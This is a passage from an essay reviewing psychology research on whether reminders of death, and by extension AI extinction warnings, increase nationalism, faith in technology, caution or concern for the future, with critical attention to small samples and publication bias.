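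The difference between the countries only just reached significance, and the published figures contain an error. The average given for all the students (3.45) is lower than the averages of both the death group (3.97) and the pain group (3.71), which is impossible. If the difference is real, extinction warnings might increase nationalism in one of the two leading AI powers and not in the other.

The best-known experiments concern support for President George W. Bush. In October 2003, Landau, Solomon and colleagues had 97 Rutgers University students write about death or watching television, then read a paragraph praising Bush's war in Iraq and his policies against terrorism (*Deliver Us From Evil*, 2004). On a five-point scale of agreement, the television group averaged 2.09 and the death group 4.16. Among 74 other Rutgers students the following February, those who wrote about death or the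 attacks of September 11, 2001, supported Bush more than those who wrote about an upcoming exam.

In May 2004 the researchers asked 157 students in the Brooklyn College cafeteria to rate either Bush or John Kerry, his Democratic opponent in that year's election. Kerry got higher ratings than Bush from students who had written about intense pain, but lower ratings from those who had written about death. The reported test statistics imply that Bush's ratings were about 1.8 standard deviations higher in the death group than in the pain group, and Kerry's about 0.75 lower.

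These effects are too large to believe. The difference in the first experiment is about 2.2 standard deviations. Landau and colleagues mention that Bush's approval rating rose from around 50 percent to around 90 percent within days of the September 11 attacks. If opinions of Bush followed a bell curve, that was a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations, so writing two short answers changed the students' opinions more than the attacks changed national opinion. The comparison is rough, because opinions probably vary less at one university than across a nation, which makes the same change equal to more standard deviations. But it is still hard to see how a classroom exercise could have nearly as large an effect as a real attack.

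Supporting Bush is also different from being nationalistic. Landau and colleagues suggest that he appealed to students thinking about death because he represented the country as president, because he had a confident, patriotic style, or because he favored aggressive military action, but they can't separate these explanations. If his style explained the effect, an extinction warning could help any confident leader, including one who promised to bring AI under international control.

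The students were moderately liberal on average, and those who wrote about death moved toward Bush regardless of their politics. The theory has trouble explaining this, because it predicts that liberals will defend liberal values, which should have led them to favor Kerry. Landau and colleagues point out that the students did not describe themselves as more conservative after writing about death. That rules out a general shift to the right, but it doesn't explain why liberals would turn to a conservative president.

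A simpler explanation is that people rally around their leader when they face a common enemy, whether or not they fear death. Landau and colleagues reply that none of the students who wrote about death mentioned terrorism or war, and that terrorism never came up in the Brooklyn experiment. These are good answers for the writing task, but they are less relevant to AI warnings, many of which mention both a deadly danger and a foreign rival. If people rally because of a common enemy, a warning focused on China is more likely to increase nationalism than one about AI itself.

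Tom Pyszczynski and colleagues studied support for violence in *Mortality Salience, Martyrdom, and Military Might* (2006), which the University of Colorado at Colorado Springs described in a press release, *Thoughts of Death Increase Support for Extreme Actions* (2006). Forty students at two Iranian universities read one statement supporting martyrdom attacks on American targets and one opposing them, both supposedly by fellow students. Students normally preferred the opponent of the attacks, but those who had answered questions about their own death preferred the supporter and were more willing to consider joining the cause. The researchers also asked 127 Rutgers students about preemptive strikes and using nuclear and chemical weapons. Writing about death or September 11 increased support for these measures compared with writing about dental pain, mainly among conservatives.

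This result comes closest to what communicators fear about AI, because the same reminder made people on both sides of a conflict more hostile. But an experiment with 20 Iranians per group has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. The American experiment had about 42 people per group, enough to detect an effect of about 0.6 with the same probability, but the groups were much smaller once the researchers divided them by political views. Both published effects are therefore probably inflated.

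### Preregistered tests of patriotism

Sætrevik and Sjåstad ran two preregistered experiments, one with 101 students in a Norwegian laboratory in 2015 and one with 784 Americans online in 2019. Participants wrote about death or toothache and later rated the writers of a patriotic essay and a critical one, much as in Many Labs 4. The patriotism score was the rating for the patriotic essay minus the rating for the critical one. Participants in both countries preferred the patriotic essay overall, so it expressed something they valued.

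The researchers also looked for signs of the theory's supposed mechanism and for effects on values other than patriotism. The Norwegians read essays about how their country should respond to terrorism, one defending democratic rights and the other favoring surveillance and censorship. They also named the colors of words on a screen while a sensor recorded their heartbeat. People do this task more slowly when a word's meaning distracts them. The Americans rated how strongly they identified with other Americans. Everyone also said how they would divide a lottery prize worth about $1 million.

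| Measure | Country | Death group | Toothache group | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for the patriotic essay | Norway | 2.3 | 2.4 | No |
| Preference for the patriotic essay | United States | 1.15 | 1.17 | No |
| Identification with Americans (1 to 7) | United States | 5.20 | 5.28 | No |
| Preference for the democratic essay | Norway | 3.1 | 2.9 | No |
| Slowing caused by death-related words | Norway | 11.9 ms | 7.2 ms | No |
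| Slowing caused by words about social groups | Norway | −2.3 ms | 11.6 ms | No |
| Heart rate variability (lower may mean stress) | Norway | 44.7 | 54.1 | No |
| Share of the prize for friends and charities | Norway | 23.1% | 16.9% | No |
| Share of the prize for friends and charities | United States | 12.7% | 14.8% | Yes, opposite to the prediction |

Only the last result is significant, and it is the opposite of what Sætrevik and Sjåstad expected. They had predicted that people thinking about death would be more generous outside the family, so that more people would remember them. With this many measures, the result may well be due to chance.

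The Norwegian experiment is weak evidence on its own. It had enough participants to detect effects as large as those in the older literature, but not small ones. It also had no separate filler task, although participants did a color-naming task and read the essays on terrorism between the death questions and the patriotic essays. A supporter of the theory could also argue that the essays on terrorism let participants defend their worldview before the researchers measured patriotism. The American experiment is harder to dismiss. It used the most common filler task in the field, a mood questionnaire, and 98 percent of participants wrote relevant answers to the questions about death or toothache. Participants rated their American identity shortly before reading the essays, but the death reminder had no effect on that rating either.

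For patriotism among the Americans, the effect size is −0.01, with an interval from about −0.15 to 0.13. If half of all Americans wanted their country to race ahead on AI, a shift of 0.13 standard deviations, the upper end of the interval, would raise that share to about 55 percent. This could matter in a close vote, but it is much smaller than the reversal in the Bush experiments.

Sætrevik and Sjåstad also checked whether conservatives and liberals had reacted in opposite ways, and found no significant difference between their reactions. But even with 784 people, they could reliably detect only a gap of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, so they may have missed a smaller one.

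These experiments do not directly contradict the older ones on Bush and on war, because liking the writer of a patriotic essay is different from voting for a president or wanting to defeat a rival. Death reminders may affect only the more aggressive attitudes. But the theory does not explain why they would strengthen support for a country's leader and its wars while leaving people's attachment to the country unchanged.

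### Could a danger to everyone unite people?

Late in his presidency, Ronald Reagan said that a threat from outer space might unite humanity. *Terror Management*, an article in Foreign Policy, mentions the remark in discussing psychologists who think climate change could do the same. The threat of extinction by AI might also lead people to defend humanity instead of their nation.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to the fear of death. It argues that countries have more room to cooperate as people come to see uncontrolled AI as more harmful, since winning a race is worth less if the resulting AI may destroy the winner. Unlike terror management theory, this argument depends on people believing the warning. Its evidence includes a 2023 poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction.

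*Drawing Attention to Global Climate Change Decreases Support for War* (Pyszczynski, Motyl and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a shared danger changes how people respond to death reminders. Pacific Standard's *Accepting a Warming Planet Could Cool Urge To Go To War* describes two of its three experiments. In one, 56 American students gave their views on a possible war with Iran. Those who had thought about their own death were more in favor of war, unless they had also imagined the consequences of global climate change.

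The other experiment took place in January 2009, during the Israeli invasion of Gaza, with 100 Muslim college students who were Palestinian citizens of Israel. They rated statements about living in peace with Israeli Jews and about whether all people share a human bond. Thinking about death and climate change increased support for peace among those with a strong sense of common humanity. Support fell slightly among those with a weak sense of it, a decrease the researchers call only marginal.

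Anyone who rejects the Iranian experiment for its size should be just as skeptical of these experiments. The comparison in the American experiment needs at least three groups and more naturally four, which would leave 14 students in each. With groups that small, the researchers could reliably detect the influence of climate change only if it altered the effect of the death reminder by about 1.5 standard deviations. The second experiment was larger, but its result depends on dividing 100 people by their belief in common humanity. According to Pacific Standard, they filled out the questionnaire about this belief last, so the earlier tasks may have influenced their answers and therefore how they were grouped.

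Later research suggests the opposite. In *The Existential Threat of Climate Change*, King and Williamson (2024) reminded 273 college-age people of death or climate change. Both reminders made participants more hostile to outsiders and less supportive of protecting the environment. This is a conference abstract with few details, but its sample is almost five times as large as the Iran experiment's. In experiments by Shanaah (2024), the threat of climate change led people to judge some minorities more negatively, especially Muslims and Pakistanis. Shanaah attributes this to a feeling that such groups threaten people's own group and its ability to act together.

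A shared danger therefore doesn't reliably make people think of themselves as members of one humanity. If Shanaah is right, it matters whether they believe they can do something about the danger together and whether they think anyone is standing in the way.

### Has anyone measured support for an AI race?

No published study appears to have tested whether a death reminder or an extinction warning makes people want their country to win an AI race. Several studies up to late 2026 come close, but each lacks either the reminder or the question about racing.

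The most useful study is *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a 2019 survey experiment by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. Americans read one of three short articles about an AI arms race with China, or no article. The first urged heavy investment to stay ahead. The second warned, quoting Elon Musk, that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people instead of destroying civilization. Participants then said whether they supported more military investment in AI and whether they supported cooperation with China, even if it meant giving up some American advantages.

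Only the article with Musk's warning had a clear effect, and it lowered support for military investment, by 27 percent according to GovAI. Communicators fear the opposite effect, but this article blamed the danger on the race itself, which gave readers an obvious reason to oppose racing. Hawking's appeal to common humanity made little difference, which is slight further evidence against the idea that such appeals unite people. Both articles warned of war rather than of machines killing everyone.

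GovAI also found almost no correlation (−0.05) between support for investment and support for cooperation, and many people wanted both. A researcher who asks only about investment might therefore mistake a general wish to do something about AI for nationalism, and would not know whether support for a joint slowdown had fallen.

Two small experiments on the online forum LessWrong used a more alarming scenario, in which the reader is president of the United States, a Chinese AI has begun rapidly improving itself, and advisers want an immediate military strike. In the first, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 people estimated the chances of future cooperation between the two countries. Those who had read the scenario put the chance of a joint pause in AI development at 19 percent, compared with 13 percent among the others. These estimates were predictions and don't show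 whether participants wanted cooperation.

*mikko's shortform* reports the second experiment, in which roughly 40 participants answered questions about their own attitudes. The scenario did not significantly change support for cooperation, which was already so high that it could hardly rise. Ninety percent of conservatives authorized the strike, compared with 20 percent of liberals, yet the two groups supported cooperation about equally. Each percentage comes from a handful of people, but the combination is plausible because someone can favor a treaty in general and still choose force in a crisis.

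The messaging firm Engagious found a similar mixture in focus groups in July and August 2026. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), some conservative men who had heard messages about catastrophic AI risks worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. Most of these men still supported a binding international agreement. The messages also recommended stronger export controls on AI chips, a policy that can appeal both to people who want to slow AI down and to people who want to beat China. The focus groups had no comparison group, so the men may have held these views before they arrived.

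In an April 2026 survey reported in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most American voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if the country might lose its lead. An extinction warning would have to change many minds before a majority wanted the US to race for the lead in AI.

Researchers could measure this fairly easily. Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults in June how important it is for their country to lead in AI development. An experimenter could have some participants read an extinction warning and others read about a different danger from AI, then ask them all that question and one about a joint slowdown with China. The experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a rise in support for racing from 50 to 55 percent. It would also have to include Chinese participants to show whether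 warnings harden attitudes in both countries.

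## Do death reminders increase faith in technology?

Communicators who advise against extinction warnings worry about nationalists and also about techno-optimists, who believe that technological progress will on the whole solve humanity's problems. A reader who turns to techno-optimism for comfort may want AI companies to go faster, since a powerful AI might cure the diseases that would otherwise kill her.

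Psychologists have tested whether thinking about death strengthens belief in progress, trust in science and support for research on extending life. Most of the positive results come from small experiments, and no published study appears to have tested whether a death reminder changes attitudes to AI.

### How technology could offer immortality

Someone who believes in progress can feel part of a story that continues after her death, which is a form of symbolic immortality. The British philosopher John Gray argues that this belief has largely replaced religion in secular societies. He sees it as the Christian hope of salvation without God, in which history still leads to a better world. An engineer who works on AI might face death more calmly because she believes she has helped to build that world.

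Technology also raises hopes of escaping death altogether. Some researchers want to extend life indefinitely by repairing the damage of aging, and some futurists expect to copy minds onto computers. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that technology would let people live as long as they wanted.

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) describes a website where people design an AI agent to carry out their wishes after they die. Hu and Long call such an agent "the first vessel of symbolic immortality" that can also act. One participant wanted the agent to retouch photos forever: "I don't want to look worse dead than I did alive." Another asked whether it could go on atoning for past wrongs. But the website asks people to plan for their own death, so these wishes don't show that thinking about death makes anyone more favorable toward AI.

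An extinction warning presents technology as the danger, so the theory's prediction is less clear. Committed techno-optimists may respond to this criticism by defending progress more fiercely, while people with weaker convictions may look for comfort in something they don't see as a threat, such as family or religion.

### Belief in progress

Bastiaan Rutjens and two colleagues at the University of Amsterdam reported three experiments on belief in progress in *Things will get better* (2009). In the first, according to Pacific Standard's *Fearing Death?*, 33 women wrote about death or dental pain and later read an essay arguing that human progress is an illusion. Those who had written about death agreed with the essay less. In the second, reading the essay made death-related thoughts more accessible. In the third, strengthening people's belief in progress weakened the effect of a death reminder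 on such thoughts and made people less defensive when reading an attack on their worldview.

These results match the theory's predictions, but an experiment with 33 people can reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or larger. The essay also attacked human progress in general, so the women who rejected it may have been defending the idea that people are becoming fairer or kinder, which doesn't require faith in technology.

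In his doctoral thesis, *Start making sense*, Rutjens (2012) expected death reminders to strengthen belief in moral progress but not in technological progress. Following Gray, he reasoned that technological progress is an observable fact and needs no faith, whereas science, in Gray's words, "cannot make humanity itself more reasonable, peaceful or civilized". Pyszczynski, one of the theory's founders, co-wrote the manuscript behind this part of the thesis. So researchers working within the theory predicted that death reminders would not increase faith in technology, although communicators expect them to.

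In the first test, 85 students each read an essay that denied moral progress, denied technological progress or complained about the Dutch railways. They then completed word puzzles, 11 of which could produce a death-related word. Those who read the attack on moral progress averaged 5.7 such words, compared with 4.7 after the attack on technological progress and 4.5 after the complaint about the railways. Only the difference between the moral progress and railway groups was significant. If faith in technology kept thoughts of death away, the attack on technological progress should also have raised the score. Other students had found the two essays on progress equally convincing, so the result probably isn't due to a weaker argument against technological progress.

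The second test used 276 adults chosen to represent the Dutch population. After writing about death or dental pain, they moved a slider between −10 (decline) and +10 (progress) to show the moral and technological change they expected over the next decade. Among the less religious, writing about death raised the moral rating by about two points. It had no significant effect on the moral rating among the more religious or on the technological rating in either group. *A march to a better world?* (2016), the journal article that followed, attributes the lack of a response among religious people mainly to Protestants, whom it describes as the least optimistic about humanity's future.

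This gives Gray's account some support, because secular people seemed to use the idea of moral progress as believers use religion. But 53 percent of the less religious participants who had written about death still expected moral decline.

The slider result is limited evidence about faith in technology, because it did not measure whether people thought technology would solve humanity's problems. More than 92 percent of participants expected technology to advance, whichever topic they had written about, but people who fear AI expect that too, and may expect faster advances than anyone else. With 276 participants, the experiment could also easily have missed an effect smaller than a third of a standard deviation.

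Feeling powerless had a different effect from thinking about death. In other experiments in the thesis, Rutjens found that people who lacked a sense of control believed more firmly in both scientific and moral progress. They also favored high-tech solutions to environmental problems, which is much closer to techno-optimism than what the slider measured. He reports similar evidence from airplane passengers, although some of them may have been thinking about dying in a crash.

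If these findings are right, a warning that humans are losing control could encourage techno-optimism as well as the group loyalty that Fritsche described. But technology is a less obvious remedy when it also causes the problem. According to the theory Rutjens was testing, people who feel powerless may instead put their faith in God or a powerful government. If they want that government to control AI, they support precaution.

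### Trust in science

*Scientific faith* (Farias, Newheiser and colleagues, 2013) compared 52 rowers about to race with 48 at a training session. The rowers rated ten statements about science on a six-point scale. Those about to race averaged 4.03 and those in training 3.54, a difference of 0.57 standard deviations. However, the researchers did not randomly assign rowers to the groups, and a race causes stress without threatening anyone's life.

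Their second experiment did use a death reminder. Sixty staff and students at two British universities wrote about either death or dental pain, and those who wrote about death agreed more with the statements about science (3.94 compared with 3.41). The effect size is about 0.6, with an interval from roughly 0.1 to 1.1. If the true effect were 0.17, the recalculated average for the whole literature, an experiment this small would detect it only about one time in ten.

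Trust in science is also a poor measure of techno-optimism. Only one of the ten statements, that science can solve every task humans face, comes close to expressing it. Most of the others present science as the best or only source of knowledge, and as Farias and colleagues point out, someone can believe that and be deeply pessimistic about the future. Many of the people who warn about AI are scientists, so a reader who trusts science more might take their warnings more seriously.

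*Meaning in Science as a Response to Existential Threat* (Zarzeczna and Preston, 2025) reports a much larger, preregistered adaptation of the second experiment, with 697 nonreligious people in Britain and the United States. Writing about death had no clear effect on whether science gave them a sense of awe, meaning and connection (effect 0.07, interval −0.07 to 0.22). The researchers measured trust in science only before the death reminder, so the original finding still needs a direct replication.

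Zarzeczna and Preston also read what people had written about their deaths. Only 35 percent described feeling anxious, and 29 percent said they were not afraid. A defender of the theory could argue that the task frightened too few people. But when the researchers left out those who were unafraid, the effect rose only to 0.10 and remained nonsignificant. Because they removed people only from the death group, though, the two groups were no longer fully comparable.

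### Support for longer lives

The psychologist Uri Lifshin and his colleagues report in *Mortality salience, religiosity, and indefinite life extension* (2018) that thinking about death made less religious people more supportive of extending life indefinitely and less inclined to believe in an afterlife. Reading an essay that presented life extension as plausible had the same two effects. The researchers think that life extension and belief in an afterlife may be competing ways to cope with the fear of death.

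Worldview defense may explain any increase in faith in technology after death reminders, but it isn't the only possible explanation. Someone who has just thought about dying has an obvious reason to want medicine to prevent it. That wish can also lead to different views of AI, since it might make a person impatient for AI to cure aging or anxious that a badly built AI will kill her first.

Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Afterlife Beliefs, Life Extension and Gender*, asked whether the prospect of a longer life reduces thoughts of death. In fall 2013, 110 American students wrote about their own deaths, filled out some questionnaires, and then read one of three articles. One claimed that people under 30 might live for up to 1,000 years, another gave evidence for consciousness after death, and a third, about teleportation, served as a neutral comparison. The students then did word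 puzzles in which up to six answers could be related to death.

| Article | Average death-related words, men | Average death-related words, women |
|---|---|---|
| Life extension | 1.58 | 2.36 |
| Teleportation | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Afterlife | 2.65 | 1.97 |

According to the abstract, reading about life extension significantly reduced men's thoughts of death compared with the control condition. Men who read about life extension had significantly fewer thoughts of death than men who read about the afterlife (*p* = 0.006), but not significantly fewer than men who read a neutral article on teleportation (*p* = 0.206). The afterlife article may simply have reminded men of death. The experiment included only 34 men, about 11 per article, and none of the differences among the women was significant. Religiosity, which had mattered in the 2018 research, did not change the effect of the articles.

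This kind of hope may still appeal to more men than women. In *Women Want the Heavens, Men Want the Earth*, Lifshin, Helm and colleagues report surveys of 5,000 students in which men supported life extension more than women did. The researchers say women's greater religiosity and men's greater investment in science explain only part of the difference.

### Attitudes to AI

The experiments closest to a test on AI used products that look human. People who think about death may want company and a sense of control, and earlier research suggests that humanlike products can provide both. That would make a friendly chatbot more appealing after a death reminder.

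*Examining the effect of mortality salience on preference for anthropomorphic products* (Sonmez, Nart and Altunışık, 2024) tested whether a death reminder makes people prefer a humanlike coffee machine. In May and June 2020, 219 Turkish students answered questions about either death and COVID-19 or film awards. They then rated one of two versions of the machine, identical except that one had buttons that looked like a pair of eyes. The death reminder did not make the version with eyes more appealing (*p* = 0.60).

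Students' reactions to a coffee machine with eyes are weak evidence of how people feel about a machine that can hold a conversation. The eyes made no difference to how much students liked the machine, so the students may hardly have noticed the eyes. The pandemic may also have kept death on the minds of students in the comparison group. A second experiment also found no significant effect of the death reminder, and it is more persuasive because participants saw both versions and strongly preferred the humanlike one.

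Surveys of attitudes to AI have not shown whether death reminders increase faith in technology. In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) asked 159 Americans about the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. People who feared the singularity more had somewhat less favorable attitudes to AI (a correlation of −0.30), and men feared it less than women. The survey did not include a death reminder. Coelho and colleagues describe studies of the singularity as "virtually nonexistent".

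### Does fear of death explain what people believe about AI?

Critics can use terror management theory to dismiss AI enthusiasts as people who can't accept that they will die. Gray's argument about progress supports this charge in general terms, and Kurzweil's predictions make it easy to apply to AI. An enthusiast who expects AI to cure aging within his lifetime has a motive to believe it.

The same argument can be used against people who fear AI. Campaigners cannot prevent their own deaths forever, but they may be able to help prevent extinction, so they might find it easier to worry about AI than about growing old. Campaigning also offers them symbolic immortality by giving them a part in saving humanity. Yet extinction would destroy everything through which they might hope to live on, so the thought of it is more frightening than the thought of their own deaths and a poor way to relieve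 that fear.

There is little evidence for either charge. Ermut (2024), in *The Interplay Between AI Exposure, Attitudes Towards AI, AI Anxiety*, found no significant relationship between attitudes to AI and existential anxieties. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, describes an online study in which less neurotic and less lonely people had more favorable views of AI's large-scale impact. Neuroticism is a general tendency to worry, so this finding isn't specific to the fear of death. It also doesn't show whose view of AI is more accurate.

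People who want to avoid death can take either side in the debate over AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote both a fable in favor of defeating aging and *Superintelligence*, one of the best-known books on the dangers of AI. Someone who hopes a safe AI will let her live for centuries has more to lose if AI turns out to be dangerous.

A belief can be true even if fear of death produced it, just as a nervous passenger may be right that an engine is on fire. Farias and colleagues make the same point about their own results, which they say carry "no judgment on the value of science as a method". Whether AI can cure aging or cause extinction depends on facts about AI, regardless of why people believe it can.

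Motives do matter when a reader has to rely on someone's word. Suppose she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, and then an expert warns her about it. If the expert would give this warning with 80 percent probability when the danger is real and 20 percent when it isn't, her estimate should rise to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31 percent.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real, and then hears an expert warn of it. If fear of death makes him more likely to warn in either case, so that the probability is 90 percent when the danger is real and 60 percent when it isn't, her estimate should rise only to 14 percent. If he would warn her whatever the facts were, it should stay at 10 percent. His motive can make the warning worthless as evidence, but it gives her no reason to lower her original estimate. The same applies to an enthusiast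 who promises her a cure for aging. If either of them offers arguments or data, she can check those without knowing why he believes them.

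## Can death reminders make people more cautious?

Terror management theorists have also studied when reminders of death lead people to protect themselves, mostly in research on health. Someone who writes a leaflet on skin cancer, like someone who warns about AI, wants readers to take a danger seriously and do something about it. The results are more encouraging for campaigners than those on nationalism, but many come from equally small experiments.

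### The terror management health model

The psychologists Jamie Goldenberg and Jamie Arndt proposed the terror management health model in *The Implications of Death for Health* (2008). It applies the distinction between proximal and distal defenses to decisions about health. People who are consciously thinking about death make such decisions with their health in mind, because doing something healthy helps them stop worrying about dying. Once the thoughts have left awareness, people care more about self-esteem and meaning, and may do something unhealthy if it makes them feel valuable. (Goldenberg and Arndt also argue that reminders of the physical body put people off procedures such as breast self-examination, but this has little to do with AI.)

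Goldenberg (2022), in *Can death be good for your health?*, illustrates the model with an experiment on women who said being tan was important to their self-esteem. The women thought about either death or another topic, then rated on a nine-point scale how much they would like to buy and use a strong sunscreen that day. Those who had thought about death wanted the sunscreen more than the others did when asked immediately, but less than the others did when asked after a delay and a distracting task.

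According to the model, the women first thought about skin cancer and later about looking attractive. An AI warning could similarly lead an engineer who is proud of his work on AI to support regulation while he is frightened and oppose it hours later. But this reversal requires thoughts of death to stay active outside awareness, and Rife and colleagues found that these thoughts mostly fade after a short delay.

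In the terror management health model, people who are consciously thinking about death are more likely to protect themselves than to deny the risk if they believe the protection works. Cooper, Goldenberg and Arndt (2010), in *Examining the Terror Management Health Model*, found that this belief and people's optimism about their own health influenced their intentions to prevent skin cancer when they were consciously thinking about death, but not when the thoughts were outside awareness. The researchers did not find this pattern after people thought about uncertainty, or when the decision concerned dental care, which is rarely a matter of life and death. The uncertainty result is slight evidence against the view that death reminders work only by making people uncertain.

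People who read a warning about AI can't protect themselves alone, so they have to believe both that regulation would reduce the danger and that public support would lead to it. If the model is right, a warning that describes only the danger should lead to more denial than one that also explains a specific policy and how it could become law.

Political support also has to last for months, whereas the early health experiments measured people's responses only once. *The Enduring Influence of Death on Health* (Morris, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2019) describes two studies that followed people for longer. In one, participants rode an exercise bike, and those who had also thought about death reported more exercise two weeks later. In the other, smokers who thought about death and then pictured an unhealthy smoker reported more attempts to quit over the next three weeks than smokers who had not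 thought about death. Both studies relied on self-reports, so some participants may have exaggerated how much they had changed.

### When the message itself mentions death

*A terror management perspective on the persuasiveness of fear appeals* (2005), by Omar Shehryar and David Hunt, reports two experiments that are closer to the situation of someone reading a warning. People saw messages against drinking and driving that mentioned different consequences. Those who were strongly committed to drinking alcohol rejected the message when the consequence was death, but not when it was arrest or serious injury. Participants reported the same level of fear in each case, so the difference doesn't seem to be due to death being more frightening.

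This resembles the backlash that some communicators expect from AI warnings. The defensive participants were people whose way of life the message criticized, much like techno-optimists reading about extinction. Campaigners might do better with techno-optimists by warning of fraud or unemployment. The result gives no reason to expect the same reaction from people who have no strong feelings about AI.

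In a later experiment, *An Empirical Comparison of the Extended Parallel Process Model* (Hunt and Shehryar, 2022) compared the health model with an older theory of how people respond to frightening messages. According to the older theory, people act on a danger if they feel able to deal with it. Otherwise they try to control their fear, for instance by denying the danger. This theory predicted people's reactions to the threat of arrest or injury. For the threat of death, how much the behavior mattered to people's view of themselves was a better predictor.

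That result fits poorly with the health model. Cooper and colleagues found that belief in the protection mattered when people were consciously thinking about death, but Hunt and Shehryar found that self-image mattered more when the message mentioned death. Both findings could be right if Hunt and Shehryar's participants had stopped thinking about death by the time they answered. However, questions about drinking and driving would probably have reminded them of the fatal accident. Both comparisons also come from the same two researchers, so the finding still needs independent replication.

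Three studies of public service advertisements, published together in 2025, had a more hopeful result. Two were laboratory studies, with 179 and 219 people, and the third was a field study with 216. Among people reminded of death, advertisements that stressed the harm of ignoring health advice worked better than those that stressed the benefit of following it at encouraging people to follow COVID-19 safety rules or get a flu vaccination. They worked better because people found them more effective as messages.

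These studies show how to word advice for people who are already thinking about death, not whether thinking about death makes people more cautious. The samples are also modest. Even if each study had only two groups, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

### Do people follow the most prominent norm?

The experiments on bail and pacifism suggest that people reminded of death may follow whichever social norm is prominent at that moment. If so, an extinction warning should increase support for precaution wherever people see precaution as normal or proper.

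The idea comes partly from research by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues on when norms influence behavior. In one experiment, people littered more in a parking area that was already littered than in a clean one, and the difference grew when they saw someone drop a flier, which drew their attention to how people behaved in that place.

Goldenberg describes an experiment that combined a norm with a death reminder. Women thought about death or another topic and, after a delay, read a fashion article. The death reminder increased their intention to suntan if the article said that "bronze is beautiful" and reduced it if the article said that "pale is pretty". It had no effect if the article praised a natural look without mentioning skin tone. On a Florida beach, people who received the pale-skin message and a subtle reminder of death were more likely to choose strong sunblock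 as a free gift.

This hypothesis is easier to refute than most in the theory because the researcher chooses the norm and so knows in advance which direction the effect should take. Schindler and colleagues reviewed 61 such experiments, with 8,195 participants and 64 effects. The average effect was 0.34, so death reminders and prominent norms together influenced people as predicted. The table shows the results after correcting for publication bias.

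| Analysis | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies, no correction | 0.34 | 0.26 to 0.41 |
| Published studies only, no correction | 0.43 | 0.37 to 0.49 |
| Regression on sampling error, straight line | −0.36 | −0.71 to 0.00 |
| Regression on sampling error, curved line | −0.03 | −0.23 to 0.17 |
| Selection model | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Estimate from significant *p*-values | 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.27 |

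Schindler and colleagues warn against reading the −0.36 as a real effect in the opposite direction, because this method gives estimates that are too low when researchers have tried several analyses and reported the best one. They conclude that the true effect is small or zero.

Schindler and colleagues' own unpublished work shows how the bias arises. The review includes 19 effects from the team of Schindler and Marc-André Reinhard. The nine published effects average 0.35, and the ten unpublished ones average −0.07. Other teams may have similar unpublished results, but when Schindler and colleagues asked for such data, including on a mailing list for terror management researchers, they received only two studies, neither of which was suitable.

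The published *p*-values look suspicious too. Among the 41 significant ones, 54 percent lay between 0.03 and 0.05. If there were no effect, about 40 percent would fall in that range, and if the studies had 80 percent power, only about 8 percent would. This excess of barely significant results suggests that some researchers kept analyzing their data until *p* fell below 0.05. However, the 16 smallest *p*-values showed signs of a real effect, so a few of the experiments may be sound.

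Without a death reminder, drawing people's attention to a norm had no significant effect on whether they followed it (−0.08), contrary to Cialdini's theory. When the norm wasn't prominent, death reminders made people follow it slightly less (−0.19). If journals select experiments in which the two factors seem to interact, chance alone can produce reversals like these.

The typical experiment in the review had only 113 participants, and Schindler and colleagues knew of no preregistered attempt to replicate the finding. A campaigner could still tell readers that most voters want stricter rules for AI, which may persuade some of them because people pay attention to what others think. But there is little reason to expect a reminder of death to make the message more persuasive.

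### Do people care more about the future?

Slowing AI down means giving up some benefits now to reduce a danger that may be years away. People might be more willing to do this if thinking about death made them value the future more.

Kelley and Schmeichel saw reasons to expect that thinking about death could make people either less patient or more patient. People who remember that life is short may want to enjoy today, but they may also want to invest in children or work that will outlast them. Among the 118 students in the experiment, those who had written about death were more willing to wait for a larger sum of money than those who had written about dental pain. The choices were hypothetical, and there was no neutral comparison group, so writing about pain may have made students less patient, rather than writing about death making them more patient. Kelley and Schmeichel asked other researchers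 to repeat this single experiment.

An earlier study by the psychologist Vladas Griskevicius and his colleagues found the opposite. After reading an article about violence and death in the 21st century, people preferred smaller rewards now to larger ones later, especially if they had grown up with few resources. Kelley and Schmeichel suggest that thinking about one's own death makes the future seem more valuable, whereas thinking about a dangerous world makes people favor immediate rewards. An extinction warning is more like the article than the writing task, so if they are right, it could make some readers less willing to sacrifice for the future.

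Timing may also matter. Kelley and Schmeichel suspect that people would focus on the present once thoughts of death had left their awareness. If so, someone who reads a warning about AI might favor precaution for a few minutes and then lose interest.

Liu and Aaker (2006) found that young adults who had lost someone close to them to cancer tended to favor the long term over the short term in their decisions. Researchers can't assign bereavement at random, so these people may have differed from the others in ways besides their loss. Losing someone close also gives a person much more to think about than reading a headline does.

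For AI policy, the most relevant research is on what people leave to later generations. *It's Only a Matter of Time*, a 2012 article by Kimberly Wade-Benzoni and three colleagues, notes that people usually give less to others in the future than to others in the present. After thinking about death, participants did the reverse. In one experiment, according to Kelley and Schmeichel, they donated more to a charity that would help needy people in the future than to one that would help needy people now. In *Legacy in Mind*, the writer Wray Herbert explains that they hoped to connect with the people who would inherit the world and to live on through them.

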